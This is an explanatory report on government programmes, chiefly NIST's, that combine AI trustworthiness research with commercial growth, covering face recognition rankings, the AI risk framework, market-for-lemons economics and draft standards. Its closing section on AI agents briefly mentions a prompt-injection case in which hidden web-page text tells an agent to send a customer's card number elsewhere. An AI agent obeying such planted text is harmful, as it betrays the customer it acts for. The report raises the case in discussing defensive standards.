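# Government programmes that combine AI trustworthiness research with commercial development

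## What governments mean by trustworthy AI, and why they link it to growth

Several governments run programmes that study how to make artificial intelligence (AI) more trustworthy and also help companies build and sell it. The United States, Britain, Singapore, France and the European Union all have at least one. Some programmes publish rankings of commercial products. Others test new models before release, fund joint research by academics and companies, or let firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. Several are led by national measurement institutes, the public bodies that maintain a country's units of measurement and test methods. The US institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "promotes innovation and cultivates trust", according to the opening line of its *Artificial intelligence* page. People disagree about whether one programme can do both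 well.

US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition, so the new term doesn't imply any particular level of ability.

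### The properties that justify reliance

An AI system is trustworthy if it has properties that justify relying on it. Trust is people's attitude towards the system, whether or not that attitude is justified. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, drew this distinction in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). People run risks when they trust an untrustworthy system, and they miss out on a good tool when they distrust a trustworthy one. A publicity campaign for AI could reduce only unjustified distrust, and might well increase misplaced trust.

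NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it goes on doing so without failure under stated conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
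| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks, such as tampering with its training data or theft of the model, and recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People who use or encounter it can get information suited to their role, and someone answers for the outcome |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it reached a decision and what the output means in context |
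| Privacy-enhanced | It limits intrusion and observation and leaves people some control over facts about themselves |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers look for and reduce bias, whether the source is data, institutions or human judgement |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because a system that gives wrong answers is undesirable even if it is secure and transparent. How much each of the other characteristics matters depends on what the system is used for. Fairness matters a great deal in software that ranks job applicants and physical safety hardly matters, while roughly the reverse is true for software that steers a crane.

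The characteristics also require different kinds of evidence. Engineers can measure accuracy by running a system on examples with known answers, provided the examples resemble real use. To measure fairness this way, they first have to choose a definition of it, and people in different cultures and lines of work choose differently. Some characteristics also conflict. To find out whether a recruitment tool treats ethnic groups alike, a tester needs data on ethnicity, which good privacy practice discourages companies from collecting. NIST holds that analysis can reveal such a trade-off and its size but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on values. Testers can therefore seldom give buyers the simple yes or no they often want on whether a system is trustworthy.

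The list is also subject to politics. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST is revising the framework.

American engineers call the checking of all these properties testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which means finding out whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. British officials more often use the term AI assurance, which also includes telling other people what the checks found.

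### What counts as innovation

Officials use "innovation" for at least four things: research, new products, wider use of existing products, and exports. Tabassi told Congress in 2023, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, that NIST's mission is to promote "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds the aim of faster "responsible AI adoption" in government and industry. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, lists investment in AI-enabled science alongside an order to promote exports of American AI.

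The British government hopes that checking AI will become an industry in its own right. CDEI pointed to the country's cyber security industry as a precedent for what AI assurance might become. In 2019, cyber security firms employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

A programme can achieve one of these aims and miss another. A research grant may produce good papers but no product. A test that exposes a poor product lowers adoption, and may be a success because it does. Saying that a programme "supported innovation" therefore tells readers little unless they know which kind of innovation is meant.

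### Who measures and who can compel

The bodies that run or advise these programmes have different powers. National measurement institutes, such as NIST, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and France's LNE, develop ways of measuring things that give the same answer in different laboratories. NIST was evaluating fingerprint-matching systems as early as the 1960s, and in July 2026 it announced a platform with exclusive data for grading AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST is not a regulator, and companies adopt its guidance voluntarily.

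A standards body brings companies, researchers and officials together to agree on written requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does this across countries, and NIST took its definitions of reliability and safety from ISO documents. The British Standards Institution (BSI) does it in Britain. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. BSI also sells audits of algorithms and datasets, so it earns money from checks based on standards it helps to write. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites this auditing service as a model.

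AI safety or security institutes are newer. They examine the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and study safeguards. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American counterpart is CAISSI, which has changed its name twice since mid-2025. It is part of NIST, so the agency that looks for faults in the industry's leading products also has a mission to promote that industry.

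Unlike all of these, a regulator has the legal power to forbid a sale or punish a company. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, for example, regulates AI that counts as a medical device.

Suppose a company has written software that reads chest X-rays. A measurement institute might work out how to measure the software's error rate, and a standards body might turn that method into a written standard. An independent laboratory could then run the test, once an accreditation body (UKAS in Britain) had confirmed that the laboratory was competent and impartial. The regulator would decide what evidence the company needs before hospitals may use the software. A security institute would probably have no role unless the software ran on a very capable general model.

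### Why a test might help good products to sell

The economic case for such programmes starts from a gap in buyers' knowledge. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the British technology trade association techUK, points out that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. These buyers see a system demonstrated but don't see its failures. CDEI split the difficulty into an information problem, which is finding out whether a system deserves trust, and a communication problem, which is conveying the finding to people who lack the expertise to check it.

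Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how such a gap can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, whose sellers know of faults that buyers cannot see. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars refuse it and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and, in turn, the price buyers offer.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen with AI. Half of the vendors in a market are reliable and half are not. Buyers value a reliable product at £100 and an unreliable one at £20. A reliable product costs £70 to make, and an unreliable one costs less than £20. If buyers could tell them apart, every sale of a reliable product would create £30 of value. They cannot, so the most that they will pay is the average:

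0.5 × £100 + 0.5 × £20 = £60

The average is less than the £70 that reliable vendors need, so they leave. Buyers realise that only unreliable products remain, and the price drops to £20. The reliable vendors would have stayed only if they had made up at least five-eighths of the market, enough to bring the average up to £70.

Suppose there is now a test that costs £5 per product and never makes a mistake. A reliable vendor spends £75 in all and can sell at up to £100. An unreliable vendor gains nothing by taking the test. This safeguard makes the market possible by bringing back the good products, and each sale creates £25 of value after the cost of the test.

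The result depends heavily on accuracy. Let half of the unreliable products pass as well. Out of every four products that vendors submit, both of the reliable ones pass and so does one of the unreliable ones. The value of a pass to a buyer is then:

(2 × £100 + 1 × £20) ÷ 3 ≈ £73

That is below the £75 that a reliable vendor has to spend, so the reliable vendors leave the market again. The unreliable ones had good reason to take the test, because £5 gave them an even chance of a much higher price. With these numbers, the test fails to keep reliable vendors in the market once more than about 45 per cent of unreliable products pass.

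The calculation also assumes that buyers know how often the test is wrong. If they think the weak test is perfect, they may pay £100 for something worth £73 on average. Vendors then do well and adoption rises even though buyers lose an average of about £27 per purchase, so rising sales alone cannot prove that a test is good.

It therefore matters who designs the test and how high the pass mark is. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who can choose whether to pay for evidence of quality and whether to disclose it. When sellers make these choices, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard for a pass, which would also reduce wasteful spending on tests. This result is theoretical, but a user study in which people chose among simulated AI products, *When Life Gives You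 AI* (2026), offers some support for the underlying idea. It found that even a simple badge could reduce harmful adoption, provided that low-accuracy labels reliably identified the bad systems.

Vendors can offer warranties and private firms can sell certificates without government help, so the argument for public money is mainly about developing test methods. Competitors can use a published method for free, which leaves no single company with much reason to pay the full cost of developing it. Shared tests help developers as well as buyers, because developers can use them to find out which techniques work. Tabassi gave the example of the Text Retrieval Conference, for which NIST builds large collections of documents that researchers use to compare search methods. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without the conference, Americans would have spent 3.5 billion more hours using search engines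 between 1999 and 2009. NIST was assessing its own programme and had to estimate how search would otherwise have developed, so the study is better evidence that the conference saved time than of how much it saved.

### Why testing might hold companies back

People who see a tension between safeguards and innovation can accept all of these calculations and still object that testing is slow and expensive. A 2021 survey cited by the UK government found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI supplier may have replaced its model by then, leaving it with a certificate for a version it no longer sells.

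Testing also burdens small firms more than large ones. The £5 test was a cost per copy sold, but much of the real cost of testing is fixed. If the test costs £50,000 for each product line, a vendor with 10,000 sales still pays £5 a copy. A vendor with 1,000 sales pays £50 a copy, which raises its total cost per copy to £120, and it has to leave the market even though its product is just as good. The break-even point is about 1,700 sales. So even a perfectly accurate test could remove small reliable firms along with the unreliable products.

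The December 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes a related complaint about law, that having fifty different state regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. One widely accepted test might ease that problem.

Standards and certification can also fix methods in place before they are ready. NIST acknowledged this risk in its 2019 plan for AI standards. Officials said in Nextgov's *NIST Lays Out Roadmap for Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards* that standards introduced too early can hinder innovation, while industry is less likely to agree voluntarily to those introduced too late. The UK government similarly worries that certifying the processes assurance firms use may suggest that experts agree when they do not, and make firms slower to adopt better methods.

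A body whose mission includes the growth of an industry also has a reason to go easy on it, as does a body that depends on fees from the companies it examines. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* reviews the economic literature, and one of its main questions is whether certifiers report accurately and without bias. CDEI pointed to the credit-rating agencies that gave their highest marks to mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and to Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to display false emissions figures during tests. Volkswagen deceived its examiners, whereas the agencies misjudged the securities, but the effect on a buyer is much the same, because more bad products pass in both cases. A pass is then worth less to an honest vendor.

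Governments hold both views, sometimes in a single document. The White House order of June 2026 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and then immediately discusses the national security problems that advanced AI creates.

Both views are still unproven, but the programmes in these five jurisdictions offer some evidence on each. If work on trustworthiness helps commerce, companies should volunteer for tests, some should be willing to pay for them, and the results should change what buyers choose. If the costs outweigh the benefits, few small firms should take part, and test methods should lag behind the products. If programmes are too close to the companies they assess, unfavourable verdicts should be rare. A single programme could fit more than one of these patterns. For example, buyers might rely on a ranking that only large vendors can afford to enter.

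## NIST's face recognition tests: public rankings of commercial products

NIST has tested face recognition software since at least 2002, and it publishes the scores under the developers' names. The programme, formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Many companies take part voluntarily, and bad results are common. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), NIST's report on the 2018 round, reports error rates on the same task from a few tenths of one per cent to more than 50 per cent. It concludes that some developers' software should not be deployed.

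### How a test runs

A developer writes its software to fit an interface that NIST specifies and submits it as a compiled library, a file that runs without revealing how the program works, so the company keeps its trade secrets. NIST runs the file on its own computers, using private photographs. The software cannot learn from them because NIST tests it exactly as submitted. NIST then publishes each entry's accuracy, speed and memory use, even if the results are poor, and every entrant agrees to this in advance. Entry is free apart from the engineers' time.

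The photographs come from ordinary government work. The main set in 2018 held 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people.

NIST tests two main tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller's face has to match a passport. In one-to-many identification, it searches for a face in a gallery that may hold photographs of millions of people. NIST has run the one-to-one test continuously since 2017. Developers may send a new version every four months, and results appear within a few weeks. Since autumn 2019, they have had to show high accuracy in that test before entering the one-to-many test, according to NIST (2019).

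### How a threshold trades one error for another

The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the system treats any pair that scores at or above it as the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that fall below it.

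Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of photographs that show the same person and a million pairs that show different people (these numbers are invented). With the threshold at 60, five same-person pairs fail to match, a false non-match rate of 0.5 per cent, and 100 different-person pairs match, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If the tester raises the threshold to 70 without changing the software, only one different-person pair matches, a rate of 1 in a million, but 20 same-person pairs fail to match, a rate of 2 per cent.

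Searching a large gallery calls for a much stricter threshold. Software that falsely matches one pair in a million will produce about 12 false matches each time it compares a stranger's face with 12 million others. In 2018 Microsoft's best entry searched a gallery of that size and failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45 per cent of searches. NIST also tested it with the threshold set so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery would raise a false alarm. At that setting the software missed the right person in 15.8 per cent of searches, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

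### How far error rates fell

In 2018 NIST exactly repeated a test it had first run on software submitted in October 2013. It had reported the first results in April 2014. The gallery held 1.6 million people both times. The table gives the miss rate of the best entry in each year.

| What counted as a miss | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
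| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person below a threshold that allows false alarms in 1 in 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Error rates fell about twentyfold without a threshold and sixfold with a strict one. The improvement was widespread, and at least 28 developers had software that outperformed the best of 2013.

Progress on mugshots has since slowed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compared the ten best one-to-one entries of the previous three years with the ten best older ones and found mugshot accuracy largely unchanged. Errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by about a third, and errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera had fallen by more than two-thirds. Klare works for ROC, a vendor that competes in the tests, but the figures come from NIST's public tables.

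By 2026 developers had entered more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test, and even middling ones now do fairly well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an entry ranked 112th at matching one border photograph to another failed to match 1.08 per cent of same-person pairs, at a false match rate of one in a million. Klare advised government buyers that dozens of suppliers are now accurate enough for them to choose on cost, support and hardware instead.

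### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Average accuracy can hide a group for whom the software works badly. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) looked for such groups by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots or came from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, or border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other photographs the researchers used country of birth and only included 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

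The NIST tests used one threshold for everyone, as nearly all systems in real use do. Many academic studies had instead compared groups at equal false match rates, which hides any difference in those rates.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most frequent among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least frequent among those born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, so training data may be part of the cause, although the study did not investigate causes.

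False non-matches followed a different pattern, and black people had the lowest rate in the American mugshots. Whether face recognition "works worse" for some group therefore depends on the type of error.

*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a report by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, interprets the same data favourably, arguing that the best algorithms have "vanishingly small differences" in error rates between groups. Grother and colleagues had reported that a few developers, including Idemia, supplied one-to-many software with no detectable difference in false alarms. For other software, though, a tiny difference per comparison can become a large one per search. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, and the gallery holds 20,000 women and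 80,000 men. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will match somebody.

According to NIST's slides, last updated in December 2025, some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019, but leading algorithms still generally perform unevenly across demographic groups. With one algorithm, East Asian women had about 200 times the false alarm rate of East European women. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave them more chances of a false match, but that explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, the gap was no more than threefold. The slides also give one-to-one test results for a version of Innovatrics' software, using a threshold meant to allow about one false match in 33,000. The actual rate was 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1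 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

### How much the tests contributed

Grother and colleagues attributed the big fall in errors to deep learning, which reached face recognition in the same years. Developers had replaced their old methods wholesale with convolutional neural networks, a kind of deep learning suited to images. NIST had also tested products before this new technique arrived, but the gains were modest. Between 2010 and 2013 the leading developer, NEC, cut its misses by less than 30 per cent, and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10 per cent.

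The tests probably did more to spread the technique than to create it. NIST sent developers technical feedback after the first phase of the 2018 round, and some of them cut their misses by as much as a factor of five between February and June. NIST also told customers to check whether their installed software predated the new methods. Some of the gain would have come anyway because the field was moving so fast, but it is impossible to tell how much without a comparable group of untested vendors, and none exists.

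NIST's demographic results suggest that vendors respond much less to published figures than to rankings based on them. From 2017 NIST gave developers of one-to-one algorithms figures on demographic differences, hoping they would fix the differences, but these were still widespread two years later. Grother and colleagues explained that a developer's main incentive in the tests was to reduce false non-matches overall. They planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists the ratio between the worst and best group for each algorithm.

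Vendors care about the ranking. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reported that Entrust had risen from 289th to 178th place. In July 2025 Paravision (2025) announced that it had the top-ranked technology from the Americas and Europe. Less than seven weeks later ROC (2025) announced that it was the leading American-made solution. New entries may have changed the order in between, but the tests also produce many rankings, and vendors can choose which to cite. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its one-to-many result in August 2026. This advertising suggests that vendors expect buyers to look at the scores, but it doesn't show how many contracts depended on the scores.

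### An attempt to price a public test

In a 2010 study under contract to NIST, the research institute RTI International estimated how much search time the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) had saved and tried to value the programme in dollars. Before TREC began in 1992, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC supplied about 750,000, with queries and judgements of which documents were relevant to each.

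For *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), Rowe, Wood and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed researchers in companies, universities and government, asking how they used TREC's resources and what value they placed on them. They scaled up the answers to a national total and compared it with the costs. They found at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits to researchers for every dollar NIST and its partners had invested, according to NIST's *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put public support at about $29 million over two decades.

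The ratio is too low in that it leaves out people who use search engines, but other weaknesses probably raise it. Researchers had to put a price on something they had received free, and those who had benefited had good reason to give a high figure. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the RTI team that TREC had helped solve real problems in the field, but had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those search companies used. Those companies had evidently found their own data and might have done so without TREC, although they would have had little reason to share it.

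The TREC ratio also doesn't transfer directly to face recognition, because much of TREC's value came from giving away collections that laboratories would otherwise have had to build. NIST keeps its main face collections secret, so the benefit of its face recognition tests has to come mostly from better information.

### What the rankings leave out

Participation is voluntary. The 2018 round covered a substantial majority of the industry, but some companies that claimed to do face recognition did not take part, and neither did most academic groups. The entries were prototypes from research laboratories, so a customer who buys from a highly ranked vendor may get a different version.

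Because NIST keeps its test photographs secret, vendors can't easily memorise the answers, but they can still tune each new version of their software to the kinds of picture NIST uses. Klare pointed out that the one-to-one table lists results for seven sets of photographs but by default sorts by only one, visa against border. Most people take that order as the overall ranking. One vendor was fifth in it despite having the second-lowest average error across all seven sets. Klare also suspected that some of the remaining mugshot errors come from identical twins or mislabelled pictures, in which case the top places partly reflect noise. NIST also had no continuing test for matching a selfie to an identity card, which banks do on a huge scale.

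Researchers at Oxford object, more fundamentally, that high scores mislead the public about how the software performs in the street. In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that the test photographs are too clean, the galleries too small and the people in them unrepresentative. They cite an independent review that could confirm as correct only eight of 42 matches from live trials by London's Metropolitan Police.

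NIST replies that uneven false match rates show up even in good photographs, so poor pictures need not be the cause. It accepts that poor pictures increase false non-matches. The London figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because software with a good test score can still raise mostly false alerts. Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist. Software that finds nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000, will raise about 59 alerts, of which only nine are right. Both sides' numbers could therefore be correct. A police force needs to know the share of alerts that are right, which depends on the crowd and the watchlist as well as the software.

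Results also depend on the staff who use the software. In many criminal investigations, the software applies no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the suspect is not in the gallery. A person then has to reject the wrong candidates, and people often make mistakes when they do this. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical* therefore calls for tests of whole systems as police actually use them.

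Better accuracy would not settle whether a use is acceptable. A watchlist camera that never made a mistake would be more effective at surveillance, which would give people who object to the surveillance more reason to oppose it. The ACLU of Missouri warns that lawmakers may overlook such problems if they only require a certain score. NIST leaves decisions about acceptable use to others, and Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference is tolerable in any biometric application. Regulators have sometimes intervened after systems were in use. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial surveillance for five years, after the company's system had produced thousands of false matches.

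### Why faces are easier to test than general-purpose AI

Government records usually show whether two photographs are of the same person, and the software outputs a single number for each pair, so a computer can mark millions of comparisons without a human judge. Engineers have agreed on how to count the errors, and an ISO standard contains the definitions. The software is small enough to give to NIST, and it doesn't change during the test. NIST also had millions of photographs from police, visa and border work, which is what agencies buy face recognition for.

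Few of these conditions hold for a general-purpose model, which may both draft contracts and repair programs. Competent judges can disagree about whether a contract is good, and a high mark for contracts is weak evidence that the model can repair programs. Developers usually run their largest models on their own servers, so a tester may have to send the secret questions to the company under test, and the company can change the model after the test. The US government tests advanced models before release, but largely in confidence, so buyers get no ranking from that work.

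Secret test data are probably the easiest of the missing conditions to supply, and the grading platform NIST announced in July 2026 has some. Agreeing on what to measure will be harder. NIST's voluntary framework, industry consortium and draft standards are meant to help with that.

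## NIST's voluntary framework, industry consortium and draft standards

In its face recognition tests, NIST chooses the measures, runs the software and publishes the scores. For AI in general, it mostly helps others do these things. It writes voluntary guidance on managing risk, brings more than 280 organisations together to work on test methods, and drafts standards for private bodies to finish. Since December 2025 it has also paid for the development of AI tools.

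### The AI Risk Management Framework

A US defence law of January 2021 directed NIST to work with companies and other agencies on a voluntary risk framework for trustworthy AI, according to NIST's *A Report to Congress*. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. It describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and contains 72 recommendations grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

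A hypothetical hospital wants to buy software that predicts which outpatients will miss their appointments. It plans to double-book any slot that will probably go unused.

Under "govern", the managers decide who is responsible for the software, which privacy and discrimination laws apply, how much risk they will accept, and what they will do if the supplier goes out of business. This work continues as long as the hospital uses the software, because someone must have the authority to act on problems.

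Under "map", staff write down what the software is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. When a prediction is wrong, two patients turn up for one slot and one has to wait. Patients with insecure jobs or poor transport have probably missed more appointments, so the software may double-book them more often, including on days when they do come. The hospital might also find at this stage that text-message reminders would be enough without AI.

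Under "measure", staff choose tests and run them. They try the software on 10,000 past appointments, of which patients missed 1,000. It flags 1,200 appointments, including 600 that patients missed, so double-booking would have filled 600 empty slots and caused 600 clashes. Staff then check the results for patients who need an interpreter. The software flags 200 of their appointments, of which they kept 140, so 70 per cent of those double bookings would have caused a clash, compared with 46 per cent for everyone else. Staff also record what they could not measure, such as whether patients who wait for an hour stop coming.

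Under "manage", the managers decide what to do about the results. They could reject the software, accept the clashes or use the predictions differently. If receptionists phone the flagged patients instead of double-booking them, a wrong prediction results in one unnecessary call. The managers also arrange monthly checks and a way to switch the software off.

NIST does not set a level of risk at which the hospital has to stop. Another hospital could get the same results, accept the clashes and follow the framework just as faithfully. A hospital's use of the framework therefore indicates something about how it makes decisions, but little about how well its software works.

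NIST has since added a 2024 profile, or supplement, on generative AI, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST is also revising version 1.0, and the cuts that the White House ordered on diversity and climate change could affect the framework's recommendations as well as its wording. The 2023 text recommends that demographically diverse teams take part in decisions about risk and that organisations assess the environmental impact of training models. The 2021 law limits the revision by requiring the framework to include common definitions of fairness and bias.

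### Who uses it, and what difference it makes

Organisations don't have to tell NIST that they use the framework, so users are hard to count. NIST collects examples of its use on a public website. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, some standards refer to the framework by name, and NIST has published "crosswalks" that match its parts to those of other frameworks. Practitioners also make such comparisons. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) matched the framework's 72 recommendations to a separate list of controls for companies adopting AI, and judged that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part.

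Texas's 2025 AI law also gives companies a legal reason to adopt NIST's guidance, even if they doubt that it improves their products. Under the law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

All of this is evidence that organisations use the framework, but it is much harder to show that using it changes outcomes. A researcher would have to compare failures at organisations that adopted the framework with failures at similar ones that did not. Careful organisations are probably more likely to adopt it, so a simple comparison would make the framework look better than it is. Adopters may also keep better records of failures, which would make it look worse.

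### The consortium and its new name

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and received more than 600 letters from organisations that wanted to take part. The consortium started with about 200 members and grew to more than 280. Its members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profit groups, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its industry consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the group would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", including wider use of American AI. NIST also set up six task groups.

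| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Contributes to a draft standard on testing |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Develops tools for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identifies gaps in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most |
| BENGAL | Works with IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks in language models |
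| AI Documentation Cards | Writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shares methods of evaluating AI that bear on chemical and biological security |

The change is partial but goes beyond the name. When NIST first sought members in 2023, it asked for expertise in safety, fairness and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), among other subjects. NIST's October 2026 list omits those three, keeps governance and explainability, and adds security vulnerabilities. NIST also revived the chemical and biological group from the old consortium. BENGAL studies misinformation, which the White House wants removed from the risk framework.

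The members' achievements are difficult to determine. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST had originally promised that the work would be "open and transparent". It now promises members a complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. In July 2026 NIST expected the work to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening.

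### What members give, own and keep secret

An organisation applies to join the consortium by offering expertise, products, data or models, and NIST vets the application. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. Successful applicants sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation.

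This contract ordinarily has one outside partner. The template in NIST (2018) gives neither side any rights to the other's earlier inventions. A consortium needs terms that suit hundreds of partners. A sample agreement that NIST published in 2026 for a food-testing consortium gives a good idea of how such a contract works, though the AI consortium has its own agreement, whose terms may differ in detail.

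Members of the food consortium may contribute staff, equipment, materials and money. NIST supplies staff and scientific supervision and may supply reference samples, but it cannot give members money. A steering committee with at least one representative from each member helps plan the research, and NIST's manager makes the final decisions.

Members keep ownership of any equipment they lend and of their earlier intellectual property. Nobody may patent inventions from the joint work, and everyone may use them free of charge. US law gives CRADA partners the option of a licence to inventions by government staff, but members of the food consortium agree in advance to decline it.

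The parties agree not to exchange proprietary information. NIST publishes members' results together, under code numbers instead of names. NIST's own work with a member's equipment or materials may produce information that would count as a trade secret or confidential business information if it had come from a company. NIST must keep such information from outsiders for five years unless the member agrees to release it.

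The rule on inventions would suit AI testing well, because a company that helped invent a test could not charge its competitors for using it, and a test is more useful to buyers if every vendor can take it. The secrecy rule would be a worse fit. If NIST found a weakness in a model lent by a developer, and the finding counted as confidential business information, NIST might have to keep it secret for five years. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

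### Limits on what members can say

Face recognition vendors advertise their NIST scores, but AI consortium members have nothing comparable to advertise. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* sets out the one statement about the consortium that the amended agreement lets them make. The statement includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and a disclaimer that NIST endorses no product or service. Members may repost NIST's announcements. To publish anything else, such as an opinion article, they send NIST the draft for clearance.

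The rule stops companies from presenting consortium membership as NIST's endorsement. A buyer could easily mistake it for one, since NIST is well respected and the consortium works on testing, but membership shows only that an organisation had something to contribute and passed NIST's vetting. The rule also prevents a university researcher who thinks that a task group is going wrong from freely saying so in public. Outsiders could use such independent accounts because there are so few official records.

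### From zero draft to standard

NIST can publish guidelines on its own authority, but a standard needs consensus in a recognised standards body. Reaching consensus can take a long time, and many people with relevant knowledge never take part. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to address both problems. NIST collects views from anyone interested, writes as complete a proposal as possible, and gives this "zero draft" to a standards body as a starting point.

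NIST first suggested four topics. After consultation it chose two, testing and public documentation, and set aside terminology for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. For testing, NIST (2025) released a detailed outline and considered comments received by 12 September 2025 for the first full draft. NIST then plans to publish that draft, revise it after further comments and submit it to a private standards body. Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Once a draft reaches SC 42, US government agencies are one group of participants among many, and the committee may change the text or decline to take it up.

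As of 30 July 2026, the testing draft was still an outline, but NIST had published a full version of the documentation draft that month. It lists the facts that a public description of a model or dataset should or could include. NIST invited comments until 16 September and said that the next revision might be the final one. The pilot had produced one full draft in sixteen months, and the formal process was still to come. The pilot could still save time if the standards body has less to argue about, but there is no finished standard to judge it by yet.

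### Standards for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can take actions by itself, such as sending email or buying goods. When an agent tries to book a flight for someone, the airline's computer has to check whom the agent represents (identity) and how much it may spend (authorisation). The agent also has to resist hijacking, for example by hidden text on a web page that instructs it to send the customer's card number elsewhere. If every company solves these problems differently, one company's agents may not work with another's systems.

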